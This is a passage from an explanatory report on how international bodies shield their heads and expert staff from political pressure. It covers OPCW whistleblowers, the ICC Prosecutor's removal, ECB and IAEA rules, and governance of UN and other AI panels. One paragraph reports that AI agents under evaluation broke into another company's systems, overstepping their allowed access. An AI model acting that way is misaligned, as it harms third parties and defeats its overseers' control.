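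The tribunal dismissed Zambon's claims of retaliation on 6 February 2025, in Judgment No. 5000. The same six groups criticised its reasoning in the Whistleblowing International Network's *Public Statement on ILOAT Judgement in the case of Dr Franscesco Zambon*. According to the statement, the judges held that Zambon did not qualify as a whistleblower because he had a "personal interest" in the report. The judges also found no evidence of retaliation, and discounted an alleged threat of dismissal because it came before publication. They admitted the groups' brief but set aside its main arguments because Zambon had not raised them himself.

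If this summary is fair, the point about personal interest is a serious obstacle for scientists. Those who wrote a finding are the most likely to notice that managers have altered it, and they all have some personal interest in their own work. Whelan, as the first Douma draft's main author, might have failed the same test. The groups had backed the losing side, however, so the judges may have had better reasons than the groups reported.

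Zambon lost on his main claim, but the tribunal held that the WHO should have publicly distanced itself from allegedly defamatory remarks the Assistant Director-General made about him. It awarded him 15,000 Swiss francs (about €16,000), nearly as much as Whelan received when he won.

The two cases suggest that the tribunal protects dissenting officials best when their employer punishes them formally. The judges have much less to review when an organisation withdraws a report or quietly stops giving its author interesting work. Requests for review of ILO judgments almost never succeed. The campaign groups cite a count of more than 160 such requests, of which one succeeded.

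### A better procedure for scientific dissent

Staff tribunals will not decide whether a cylinder fell from a helicopter, and their judges are poorly qualified to do so. An organisation that depends on technical findings needs its own way of dealing with disagreement about them before publication.

The simplest improvement would be to record inspectors' disagreements. The International Court of Justice publishes the opinions of judges who disagree with a ruling, and the ruling still binds the parties. The OPCW could let an inspector add a short signed or anonymous statement to a report, followed by the team's answer. Member states would have learned in March 2019 most of what they later learned from leaks if the report had included a page on Henderson's calculations and another on the first toxicologists. The OPCW could remove names and protected details, as it does from the rest of its reports.

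The right to add a statement should depend on what a person contributed, because the OPCW dismissed Henderson's work partly on the ground that he had never formally joined the Mission. Each statement should be dated and list the evidence its author had seen, so that readers could allow for the seven months of analysis that Whelan and Henderson missed. A dissenter should not be able to stop publication, because that would give the minority a veto. Hammarskjöld made the same argument about outvoted governments.

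Recording dissent has drawbacks. Russia would certainly have quoted Henderson's statement, and a government might push one of its nationals on the staff to write a dissent on its behalf. That danger is greatest with seconded officials. But Russia used the leaked assessment even though it was never published, and no official answer was printed beside it. A published dissent also has to give reasons, which other specialists can check.

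When a disagreement is too important to leave unresolved, the organisation could send the disputed evidence to outside scientists who have signed secrecy agreements and had no part in the original work. Managers whose decisions are in question should not choose these scientists alone. The OPCW brought in new experts for its 2023 report on Douma, but that report came almost five years after the attack. Maté also objects that the new toxicologist assessed witness accounts and did not address the first group's opinion about the foaming seen in the videos. Whatever the merits of that opinion, a reviewer should receive the exact point in dispute and answer it. An authorised review might also have removed Henderson's motive for finding his own professors.

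Inspectors would still need somewhere to take a complaint about the managers themselves. Current and former staff should be able to send classified material to a designated office without committing a breach, as long as they do so securely and send it to nobody else. The office should have to respond to the substance of a complaint by a fixed date. This rule would have protected Whelan's letters to Arias but not Henderson's USB drive.

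That office cannot report to the Director-General on complaints about the Director-General. It could not simply report to the member states either, because they include both the governments that bombed Syria and the one that defended it. A more plausible choice would be an outside ombudsman who serves a single fixed term and can order a scientific review but not rewrite the findings. Governments would still have to appoint the ombudsman and fund the office, so the ombudsman would need the same protection from pressure as the officials who bring complaints.

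## How do other international bodies protect their heads, and has it worked?

The UN and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), like the OPCW, have no clause on dismissing their heads. The International Criminal Court (ICC) and the European Central Bank (ECB) list the grounds for removal, and judges make the final decision at the ECB. In one case, a court reinstated a suspended central bank governor. In most other cases where a powerful government wanted someone removed, it waited for the term to end.

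### The rules on paper

Under Article 97 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the recommendation of the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a candidate. The Charter does not fix the length of the term, so the General Assembly set it at five years in a 1946 resolution, with the possibility of five more. In the same resolution, the Assembly asked governments not to offer a Secretary-General, at least immediately after retirement, any post in which confidential knowledge might embarrass other members.

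A dismissed UN Secretary-General would struggle to find a court to hear the case, because the UN's staff tribunals were not designed for complaints brought by the Secretary-General. They hear complaints against the Secretary-General, who represents the organisation as employer.

The IAEA's 35-state Board of Governors appoints the Director General for four years with the approval of the agency's General Conference. The IAEA Statute does not limit the number of terms, and Sigvard Eklund of Sweden served five between 1961 and 1981. The Statute makes the Director General "subject to the control of the Board of Governors", which is stronger wording than the OPCW's. But the IAEA accepts the jurisdiction of the ILO Administrative Tribunal, so a dismissed Director General could rely on the 2003 ruling in Bustani's case.

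The ICC's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, gives the Prosecutor a single term of nine years, so no government can influence the Prosecutor by offering support for a second term. Article 46 allows removal for serious misconduct, a serious breach of duty or inability to do the job. Removal needs an absolute majority of all member states, so abstentions count against it. The court's judges are better protected, because two-thirds of the other judges must recommend a judge's removal before two-thirds of the member states can approve it. Member states can remove the Prosecutor without a recommendation from the judges, even though the Prosecutor decides which politicians and generals to pursue.

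Under Article 14.2 of the Statute of the ECB and the European System of Central Banks, a country can dismiss the governor of its national central bank only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job. Governors are national officials, but EU law forbids them to take instructions from any government, and those from the euro area also sit on the ECB's Governing Council, which sets interest rates. A dismissed governor or the Governing Council can challenge the dismissal directly in the EU's Court of Justice. Governments have no vote on removing the ECB's president or the other five members of its Executive Board.

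| Office | Term | Grounds for removal | Who decides | Review by a court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Secretary-General | Five years, in practice renewable once | None listed | Not specified | No court named |
| IAEA Director General | Four years, renewable without limit | None listed | Not specified | ILO tribunal, untested |
| ICC Prosecutor | Nine years, not renewable | Serious misconduct, serious breach of duty, inability | Absolute majority of member states (63 of 125) | ILO tribunal, untested |
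| National central bank governor in the EU | At least five years, renewal left to national law | Serious misconduct, no longer meeting the conditions of the job | National authorities | EU Court of Justice |
| ECB president and Executive Board | Eight years, not renewable | Same as for governors | EU Court of Justice, at the request of the ECB's Governing Council or Executive Board | The court takes the decision itself |

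### The Latvian governor who got his job back

Latvia's anti-corruption bureau detained the country's central bank governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, in February 2018 on suspicion of taking bribes linked to a Latvian commercial bank. It released him on bail two days later but barred him from carrying out his duties as governor. Rimšēvičs denied the accusations and challenged the ban at the Court of Justice, and the ECB brought its own case.

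Latvia argued that it had not relieved Rimšēvičs of his office, because he was still formally the governor and the ban was a temporary measure in a criminal investigation. If the court had accepted this, any government could have avoided Article 14.2 by suspending governors without ever dismissing them. The judges instead looked at the effect of the ban, much as the ILO tribunal had looked at the effect of the OPCW vote, and held that a temporary ban could also be used to put pressure on a governor.

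In its judgment of 26 February 2019, the EU court annulled the ban because Latvia had not produced enough evidence to indicate serious misconduct. The judges did not decide whether Rimšēvičs was guilty, and the criminal case continued. It was unusual for the court to cancel a national decision directly. In a case against a member state, it normally declares that the state has broken the law and leaves the state to correct the breach.

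After about a year out of office under the ban, Rimšēvičs went back to work and served the last ten months or so of his term, which ended that December. In July 2018 the court's president had also ordered Latvia to let him name a substitute for the ECB's Governing Council, an order with no equivalent in Bustani's case. Latvia's seat therefore did not have to stay empty while the proceedings continued.

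The OPCW was also the defendant in Bustani's case, because it had dismissed him. The ECB, by contrast, had lost a member of its own council through someone else's decision, and it had the money, lawyers and legal right to sue. Latvia could not ignore the ruling without defying a court whose authority it accepts across all of EU law. Few international organisations can offer their heads any of these protections.

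In December 2023 a court in Riga found Rimšēvičs guilty of corruption and sentenced him to six years in prison, and he appealed. The strongest protection in this comparison may therefore have kept a corrupt official in office for ten months. That does not make the 2019 judgment wrong, because Latvia could have kept him out by showing the judges enough of its evidence. This requirement can't depend on whether the accusation later proves true, since officials need the protection before anyone knows.

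### The case against the ICC Prosecutor

Karim Khan, a British barrister, became the ICC's Prosecutor in 2021. In 2024 the court received allegations that he had sexually harassed a woman on his staff, which he has always denied. That November the court's judges issued an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, whom Khan had been investigating. The court therefore had to be independent enough of its most powerful official to deal with any misconduct by him, while he had to be safe from governments that disliked his work.

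The ICC's Independent Oversight Mechanism, which handled such cases, closed the matter in 2024 because the woman had not filed a formal complaint. Laucci (2026), a defence lawyer at the court who is very critical of the proceedings, argues that the Mechanism's mandate did not require one. The court had never written that mandate into its internal rules, and he suspects that the Mechanism feared a legal challenge as a result, though he more or less concedes that this is speculative. The ICC's bar association had pointed out the gap in 2018, when Karim Khan was the association's president.

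The member states then turned to the UN's internal investigators in November 2024, and Khan went on leave the following May, according to the timeline in UN News' *International Criminal Court Prosecutor Karim Khan dismissed* (2026). *Removing the ICC Prosecutor?* (Jimenez Martinez and Vasiliev, 2026) describes the outside investigation as having no basis in the court's statute. The member states amended the rules to allow such an investigation in December 2025, when the investigators were finishing their report.

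### Three judges and a committee of diplomats

The governments had promised an independent legal opinion. In June 2025 the presidency of the Assembly of States Parties, the meeting of all the ICC's members, announced in its *Statement by the ASP Presidency* (2025) that the UN report would go to outside judicial experts. They would assist the Bureau, the 21-state committee that runs the Assembly between sessions. Three judges began work in December and delivered their opinion in March 2026.

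Their opinion is confidential. Middle East Eye reported that it was unanimous, and according to leaks that Laucci cites, the judges found that the investigation had not proved misconduct "beyond reasonable doubt", the standard the ILO tribunal applies to disciplinary cases. The UN investigators had used a lower standard, which asks only whether there are reasonable grounds to believe that misconduct occurred. Even the UN's own tribunals require less than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

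The judges also relied only on the written file. Scottish Legal News' *ICC governing body to assess judges’ advice in Karim Khan misconduct case* reports that they did not cross-examine witnesses. Their opinion addressed only what one report had proved, and they had not heard the woman or Khan give evidence, so Khan's lawyers went too far in calling it an exoneration.

The Bureau rejected the opinion. Laucci (2026) reported in April that the vote was 15 to four with two abstentions, and named Kenya, Senegal, Sierra Leone and South Africa as the four opponents. He could not check the vote against the classified documents. On 8 June the Bureau suspended Khan and referred the case to the Assembly. Documents seen by the Associated Press show that the Bureau found he had had a sexual relationship with the woman and had tried to stop her from pursuing her allegations (Quell, 2026, *ICC member states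 gather to vote on chief prosecutor following scandal*). Khan disputes both findings.

The main legal dispute is whether the Bureau was allowed to do this. Laucci reads the December 2025 rules as letting the Bureau reassess how serious misconduct was once the panel had found it, but not find misconduct where the panel had found none. He admits that one of the Assembly's procedural rules suggests otherwise, but argues that the court's own rules of procedure rank higher. Jimenez Martinez and Vasiliev think the Bureau could depart from the panel's conclusions if it gave the member states its legal reasons before they voted. Their reading fits the panel's advisory role better, but it makes the panel a weak safeguard, because a committee of diplomats can overrule it by explaining why.

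### The vote of 24 July

The Assembly met in New York and removed Khan by secret ballot, almost four years before his term was due to end. The United Nations' *Special session of the Assembly on disciplinary proceedings involving an elected official* includes a transcript of the closing meeting, in which the president announced that 82 states had found serious misconduct and a serious breach of duty and had decided to remove him.

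The majority required was in some doubt before the session. Jimenez Martinez and Vasiliev argued that the Assembly had to vote twice, first to find serious misconduct by two-thirds of those present and voting, and then to remove him with 63 votes. On the morning of the vote, a motion that would have made removal harder failed, according to ABC News' *The ICC looks ahead after the ouster of its chief prosecutor* (2026), and the Assembly finished hours ahead of schedule.

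The doubt probably made no difference. Eighty-two is two-thirds of 123, so the stricter test could have saved Khan only if at least 124 of the 125 members had voted for or against. The United Nations transcript of the session's opening meeting shows that eleven members were liable to lose their votes over arrears, although some had asked for waivers.

Bustani lost his job at the OPCW on the votes of 33% of its members, in a roll-call that the United States, the largest contributor, could watch, whereas Khan was removed by 66% in a secret ballot. Under the ICC's rule, the motion against Bustani would have needed 73 votes and would have failed with 48. The United States would no doubt have lobbied harder for 73 votes, but 43 governments had already chosen to abstain.

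Khan could not attend the vote on his removal because the Assembly chose to hold it in New York. The United States, which is not a member of the court, had sanctioned him over the investigation of Israeli officials, and the sanctions barred him from entering the country, according to ABC News' *Fate of ICC chief prosecutor heads to unprecedented vote* (2026). His lawyers objected that no fair legal system denies a hearing to a person facing such a penalty. The Assembly's president answered that the states had his written submissions and had fully respected his rights. The Rome Statute guarantees a "full opportunity" to present evidence and make submissions. A session in The Hague, where the court sits, would have avoided the problem, although Jimenez Martinez and Vasiliev note that more states can attend in New York.

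### Was it political?

Khan says the allegations are part of a conspiracy to punish him for investigating Israeli officials. Josep Borrell, the EU's former foreign policy chief, also called them a plot against the court. The UN investigators' report, which the Associated Press has seen, says several credible witnesses dismissed the idea that the woman was a spy, and she has strenuously denied being part of any plot.

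The pattern of support does not fit the conspiracy theory well either. The United States is not a member of the court, so it had no vote. The Netherlands, France and Norway, the only states to announce their position beforehand, all support the court. Palestinian organisations had accused the Bureau of "unwarranted political interference", but after the vote the Palestinian ambassador to the Netherlands said it was not a proxy vote on any of the court's investigations. FIDH's *International Criminal Court Prosecutor’s removal* (2026), a statement by an international federation of human rights groups, welcomed the decision and condemned the political attacks on the court as a separate matter. Some governments may still have been glad of the opportunity, but the secret ballot, which protects them from pressure, also hides their reasons.

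Removing Khan did not cancel the warrant for Netanyahu, because only the court's judges can withdraw it. Khan's two deputies also continued to run the office. A government that wanted the Israeli case dropped would therefore have gained little from his dismissal, so this division of powers may protect the court's work better than Article 46 protects the Prosecutor.

### Khan's chances at the ILO tribunal

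Khan intends to challenge his removal, and the ILO tribunal is the obvious place to do it. Jimenez Martinez and Vasiliev doubt that the tribunal has the power to review a political decision by all the members to remove an elected official. It rejected much the same objection in 2003, when it treated the vote against Bustani as the end of an employment contract. The ICC would have to show why an elected Prosecutor is different from an appointed Director-General.

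On the merits, the ICC is in a far better position than the OPCW was. Its treaty provides for removal, the Assembly relied on a listed ground, and outside investigators had examined specific allegations. But the 2003 ruling also required an effective defence before an independent and impartial body. The only body in Khan's case that clearly fits that description seems to have found the misconduct unproved, and the states overruled it. The tribunal would have to decide whether it is enough for such a body to exist or whether governments must also respect its findings. If they must, Khan could win even though the allegations against him were much more serious than the complaints about Bustani's budgets.

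Even if he wins the case, he is unlikely to return to office, because the decision took effect at once and an election for his successor could be over before the judges rule. Laucci wrote in September 2026 that the Assembly had announced no timetable for that election. The last election took nearly 18 months.

### Waiting for the term to end

A government that lacks the votes or the grounds for a dismissal can try to prevent a second term. The United States did this to Boutros Boutros-Ghali, an Egyptian diplomat who became UN Secretary-General in 1992. US officials blamed him for slow reform of the UN and for friction over the war in Bosnia, and he had become a target in the 1996 presidential campaign. On 19 November 1996, 14 of the Security Council's 15 members voted to give him another term, but the United States vetoed it. Kofi Annan of Ghana succeeded him in January 1997.

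The United States could end a Secretary-General's career with its veto, without having to prove anything or persuade anyone. But it had to agree to a successor whom the other permanent members would also accept, and the veto did not guarantee a compliant one. The replacement, Annan, later called the American-led invasion of Iraq illegal.

The Soviet Union had tried the same method against Trygve Lie in 1950, after he supported the UN's intervention in Korea. The General Assembly got round the Soviet veto by voting, by a large majority, to extend his term for three years. But the Assembly could not make the Soviet Union work with him, and it refused to. Lie announced his resignation in November 1952.

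Robert Watson, an atmospheric scientist, chaired the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. In February 2001 a lobbyist for the oil company ExxonMobil asked the White House in a memo whether the United States could have Watson replaced. A year later the United States backed Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist, for the post. On 19 April 2002, three days before the OPCW vote, Pachauri won by 76 votes to Watson's 49, with seven for a Brazilian candidate.

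The United States had only one of 132 votes, so the memo is not enough to credit ExxonMobil with Watson's defeat. Many developing countries wanted a chair from the developing world, and Watson had already led the panel through one full assessment. American support for Pachauri certainly hurt Watson, but nobody can say whether he would have won if the United States had backed him.

If the replacement was meant to make the panel less outspoken, it failed. Under Pachauri, the IPCC reported in 2007 that climate warming was "unequivocal" and very probably due mostly to human activity. Hundreds of scientists write the IPCC's reports, and governments approve the summaries line by line, so a new chair has limited influence over the conclusions. Like the ICC's judges in the Netanyahu case, these scientists gave their institution some protection that did not depend on who led it.

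### Why the effort against ElBaradei failed

Mohamed ElBaradei, an Egyptian lawyer, became head of the IAEA in 1997. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, he told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, and he later resisted American pressure to take a harder line on Iran. The Bush administration opposed his bid for a third term, and John Bolton, who had run the campaign against Bustani, was closely involved in that effort.

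The United States officially argued that heads of UN agencies should serve no more than two terms, a policy of the Geneva Group, an association of large contributors. The principle is respectable, since a term limit reduces the time a head spends seeking votes. But the IAEA's previous two Directors General had served 16 and 20 years. The Washington Post reported in December 2004 that the Bush administration had also intercepted dozens of ElBaradei's telephone calls with Iranian diplomats, looking for material to use against him.

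The United States needed a rival candidate but could not find one who would stand. Alexander Downer, the Australian foreign minister, was the most discussed possibility. When nominations closed at the end of 2004, ElBaradei was the only candidate. In June 2005 he met Condoleezza Rice, the US Secretary of State, and the United States dropped its opposition. The Board reappointed him by consensus a few days later, and that October he and the IAEA won the Nobel Peace Prize.

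The voting rule explains much of the difference between ElBaradei's case and Boutros-Ghali's. The IAEA's 35-member Board appoints the agency's head by a two-thirds majority and no member has a veto, so the United States needed about 11 other governments to block ElBaradei in 2005, and it could not get them. In 1996 it blocked Boutros-Ghali alone by using its veto in the Security Council, where the other 14 members voted for him.

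Politics also helped ElBaradei. By 2005 it was clear that he had been right about Iraq, and European governments were negotiating with Iran and wanted continuity at the agency. Bustani had not been vindicated in this way when the OPCW voted in 2002, and his organisation was short of money. The two-thirds rule gave ElBaradei a chance, but a less respected Director General might still have lost.

### Sanctions on individuals

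A government outside an organisation has no vote in it, but it can sanction the organisation's officials. The United States has done this to ICC officials since President Trump issued an executive order in February 2025. Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions 2 More International Criminal Court Officials* (2026) reports that the latest round of sanctions, on 18 August 2026, relied on the same order. It covered Tomoko Akane, the Japanese judge who is the court's president, and Abdoulaye Seye, a senior trial lawyer from Senegal.

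The sanctions freeze any assets that come under American jurisdiction or pass through the American financial system (Lee, *US hits ICC president and senior prosecutor with sanctions*, 2026). Many banks depend on that system, so the sanctions also affect people who have never worked in the United States. Washington's stated reason is that the ICC has no right to investigate Americans and Israelis, whose countries never joined it. The court called the measures a "flagrant attack" on its independence (ABC News, *ICC slams US decision to sanction court's president, prosecution lawyer*, 2026).

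By Laucci's count, the people under sanctions by September 2026 included the president, nine other judges, both deputy prosecutors and Khan. He also lists a staff member, apparently Seye, who was standing for election as a judge. Sanctions on a candidate can influence an election in which Washington has no vote, because member states may hesitate to choose a judge who will have trouble opening a bank account.

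Tenure rules do not help against this. The judges cannot lose their posts without their colleagues' consent, so a hostile government has good reason to target them personally instead of trying to remove them. The Rome Statute obliges states to respect the privileges and immunities of the Prosecutor and the judges, much as the UN Charter commits states not to influence staff, but the United States has not ratified the Statute and is not bound by it. Laucci complains that no member state has taken the matter to the International Court of Justice.

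The sanctions have not forced the court to withdraw its warrants, and the American campaign against it now goes beyond them. On 13 July 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to dismantle the court, "if necessary, brick by brick", and urged its members to leave. Venezuela announced its withdrawal hours after the vote on Khan. Burkina Faso, Chad, Mali and Niger are also leaving, but Laucci points out that at least three of the four had announced this in 2025, so Rubio's appeal cannot explain those decisions.

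### What the numbers show

The records of individual organisations suggest that open dismissal is rare. No UN Secretary-General or IAEA Director General has been voted out in mid-term. Of the eight people who led the UN before António Guterres, one resigned after a boycott, one died in office, and two, Boutros-Ghali and Kurt Waldheim of Austria, sought another term but were vetoed. China repeatedly blocked Waldheim's bid for a third term in 1981. Eight people are far too few for statistics, and the figures leave out heads who kept their jobs by yielding to pressure.

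Economists have studied larger numbers of central bank governors, who are similarly appointed by politicians who then have to leave them alone. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti used data from 1950 to 1989 on up to 72 countries. They scored each country's law on matters such as the governor's term and the grounds for dismissal, and separately measured how often governors actually left. In rich countries, stronger legal protection went with lower inflation. In developing countries it did not, but high turnover of governors went with high inflation. The legal scores were a poor guide to practice in countries where governments could ignore the law.

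*When Is a Central Bank Governor Replaced?* (Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and Jakob de Haan, 2010) examined governors' departures before the end of their legal terms in 137 countries between 1970 and 2004. Governors were more likely to leave early during political instability, around elections and when inflation was high. High inflation can be a fair reason to replace a governor, but an election does not show how well the governor has performed.

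An international organisation resembles the weaker legal systems in these studies more than the stronger ones, because it has no police or courts of its own to make governments obey. Rimšēvičs could turn to a court that a state could not easily defy. Copying the wording of Article 14.2 would therefore probably give the heads of other organisations less protection than he had.

### Which protections stopped a removal?

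Only the EU court reversed a removal while the official still had time to serve. A voting rule that gave no state a veto helped ElBaradei win a third term. The ILO tribunal awarded Bustani compensation after he had been dismissed. The ICC's procedure made Khan's dismissal slow and demanding, because governments had to bring a specific charge, wait 16 months for an investigation and an opinion, and find 63 votes.

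If Khan did what the Bureau found, the rules should have let the members remove him, so his removal alone does not show that his protection failed. A system that nobody can use against a guilty official has also failed. The fairer criticism is that the states wrote part of the procedure during the case and then set aside the judges they had chosen. Khan would have had reason to complain about that whether or not he was guilty.

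Members of the ECB's Executive Board have the best protection of all on paper, because they serve one long term and a court decides on dismissals. No government has ever removed a member through that court. But in 2011 the Italian Mario Draghi was about to become ECB president, which would leave two Italians and no French citizen on the board. France wanted the other Italian, Lorenzo Bini Smaghi, to make room, and the Italian prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi, publicly asked him to go. Bini Smaghi at first refused, citing the bank's independence, but resigned at the end of the year, 17 months early, and a Frenchman took his seat.

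## What do existing and proposed international AI bodies say about their leaders' independence?

No worldwide body can yet order a company or a government to stop developing an AI system. The two main international bodies in late 2026, a UN scientific panel and the International AI Safety Report, assess evidence and have no executive head like the OPCW's. Stronger bodies exist only as proposals. One detailed draft would give a Director-General emergency powers over AI development and let the United States and China recall that person without giving a reason.

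### The UN's scientific panel

The UN set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to assess the opportunities, risks and effects of AI outside the military field. Its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The members elect two Co-Chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. In March 2026 they chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

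According to the UN's *FAQ*, Under-Secretary-General Amandeep Gill, not the Co-Chairs, coordinates the secretariat, with staff from his own office and other UN bodies. Those officials are international civil servants, and Article 100 applies to them. The panel's members are not international civil servants, because the resolution barred UN employees from selection. The resolution asks members to ensure "scientific independence and integrity", but it does not forbid them to take instructions from a government or an employer, and it does not commit governments not to influence them.

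The resolution also has no clause on removing a member or a Co-Chair. The members could presumably replace a Co-Chair they had elected, but it is unclear whether the General Assembly could dismiss a member before their term ends, or on what grounds. A dismissed member probably could not appeal to a staff tribunal.

### How the members got their seats

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, according to the Inquirer, and the Secretary-General recommended 40 of them to the General Assembly. No more than two of the 40 could share a nationality or an affiliation.

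In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list. According to the UN's account of the meeting, the Assembly approved it by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United States also said it would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence.

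The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so a government could not reject a single nominee. Ukraine had serious reservations about the Russian nominee, who it said had close links to Russian state institutions and helped to manage a leading state-owned bank, but it could object only by abstaining or voting against all 40 nominees. No state had a veto. The United States alone had ended Boutros-Ghali's tenure as Secretary-General in 1996, but it needed a majority to block the list, and only one other state voted with it. The procedure also gives the Secretary-General a great deal of influence, because he chooses the nominees.

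Governments disagreed more about what would happen after the appointments. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for developing countries, recalls in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that those countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have a larger role in nominations. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed a council of 40 states that could amend and approve the panel's reports by a two-thirds vote. The resolution created no such council, and the panel's findings do not need approval, unlike the climate panel's summaries.

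The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has already used this freedom to examine a named company. In September 2026 it published a brief on an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarised the main finding, that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control AI agents. The panel would have struggled to publish that within months if governments had needed to agree on the wording first. But the brief is not binding, because the panel cannot set or enforce rules.

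### Employers, donors and an early review

Panel members have other jobs, and some work for the companies whose products the panel assesses. Oweke counts four whose main job is at a large American technology company. CTV News names Joelle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft. A member who expects to stay at such a company is in a similar position to an official seconded by a government.

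The resolution required candidates to declare financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and it requires members to keep their declarations up to date. A June 2025 draft from the UN (2025) had only encouraged disclosure. But the final text does not require the UN to publish the declarations, and it has no rule on when a member with a conflict of interest must step aside.

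In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticised the panel in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* for publishing no individual declarations. The panel's first report listed its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth, but gave no amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues stressed that this was not evidence of capture. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. Publishing the declarations would let outsiders judge how serious such ties are.

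Tucker and colleagues also objected that the first report included the statement "no member endorses every point" but did not show where the members disagreed. Readers of the OPCW's Douma report could not see the disagreements behind it either. The resolution left the members to decide how to handle differences of opinion, and in February Britain had asked the new members to agree on a procedure and publish it.

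The panel's funding is less secure than the OPCW's. Under the resolution, the Secretary-General must support the panel within existing resources, and governments, companies and foundations are invited to make voluntary contributions, which the UN must make public. These donors can stop giving at any time, whereas OPCW member states have a legal duty to pay their assessed contributions.

Governments also have an easier way to deal with an unwelcome panel than dismissing its members. The members' terms run until 11 February 2029, but the General Assembly may decide on the panel's future during a review planned for 2027. It could then end the panel or rewrite its mandate without accusing anyone of misconduct.

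The European Union went further in protecting the experts who advise it under its AI Act. They may not seek or take instructions from anyone, and their declarations of interests are public. A draft rule quoted by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, covered the case of an expert being dismissed mid-term and replaced for the rest of the term. The EU's experts have less freedom than the UN's in one respect. They need their secretariat's agreement to adopt rules of procedure, according to Springlex's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), a copy of the EU regulation.

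### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its Chair has more personal authority than the UN panel's Co-Chairs. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which set out the rules for the first edition, gives the Chair the final say on the scope, the writers and the wording. Participating governments nominate experts to an advisory panel, which comments on drafts but cannot block them.

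Those rules also say that if a member of the advisory panel still disagrees with a near-final draft, the report can record the objection in a footnote or an appendix. The OPCW's inspectors had no such right. Here it belongs to the experts whom governments nominate, not to the people who write the report.

The rules do not cover the Chair's appointment, term or removal. Britain commissioned Bengio for the first report, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024). In January 2025 the UK government (2025) announced that he would remain Chair for that year and that Britain would keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries agreed on a long-term international home for it. A government that disliked a report would therefore gain most by lobbying the UK government, which could presumably choose a different Chair for the next edition.

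The 2026 edition states that its writers had "full discretion" over the content (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The secretariat was still partly British, with members working at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and at Mila, a Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. They were not international civil servants, so Article 100 did not apply to them. More than 30 countries and organisations nominated advisers, but the United States is not on the printed list.

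The report makes no policy recommendations, which gives governments less reason to interfere. But it depends heavily on Bengio's reputation, as the UN panel has since March 2026, so an attack on his credibility could damage both.

### National institutes

Britain, the United States and several other countries have set up institutes that test advanced AI models or study their risks. The institutes began cooperating in an international network in 2024. The network is not based on a treaty and cannot overrule a member's government. The institutes' directors are national officials whom their own governments can instruct and, subject to national employment law, replace.

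In February 2025, about two weeks after President Trump returned to office, Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, announced that she was leaving. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The timing alone does not establish that anyone forced her out. A new government is also entitled to choose who runs a national institute, whereas no single government may choose the head of the OPCW.

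### A Director-General whom two governments could recall

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, argues that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains MIRI's draft of a treaty to stop anyone from building such AI. Scher and colleagues present the text as an example for negotiators and accept that governments are not yet willing to sign it.

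Article III of the draft sets up an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General. At first, the Council would consist only of the United States and China. It appoints the Director-General for four years, renewable once, as at the OPCW, and "can recall" the Director-General. The article lists no grounds for a recall and provides for no hearing, compensation or tribunal.

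The Director-General would have far more direct power than José Bustani had. The draft bans new AI training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for those that use more than 10<sup>22</sup>. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General could change these limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Lowering the upper limit to 10<sup>23</sup>, for example, would immediately ban every new run between 10<sup>23</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

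The Council takes all "proactive" decisions by consensus. If that includes a recall, neither the United States nor China could remove a Director-General without the other's agreement. That would give some protection against a single hostile government, which is what Bustani faced at first. But either government could refuse a second term, block the budget or veto a decision of the technical body, so the Director-General would have to keep both satisfied to get anything done.

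The consensus rule does not protect the Director-General when the two governments agree. In 2002 the United States had to win over 47 other governments in a public vote and state a reason, however vague. Under the draft, it would need the agreement of only one other government and would not have to give a reason. A power of recall without listed grounds looks very much like the "unfettered discretion" that the ILO tribunal condemned in Bustani's case, although a Director-General who took this job would at least know the terms in advance.

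Article III also places no duties like those in Article 100 on the Director-General or on governments. The Council's members would fund the regular budget through assessed contributions, on a scale they set themselves. At first only two members would pay, so the loss of either one's contribution could be much worse than the loss of the American 22% at the OPCW.

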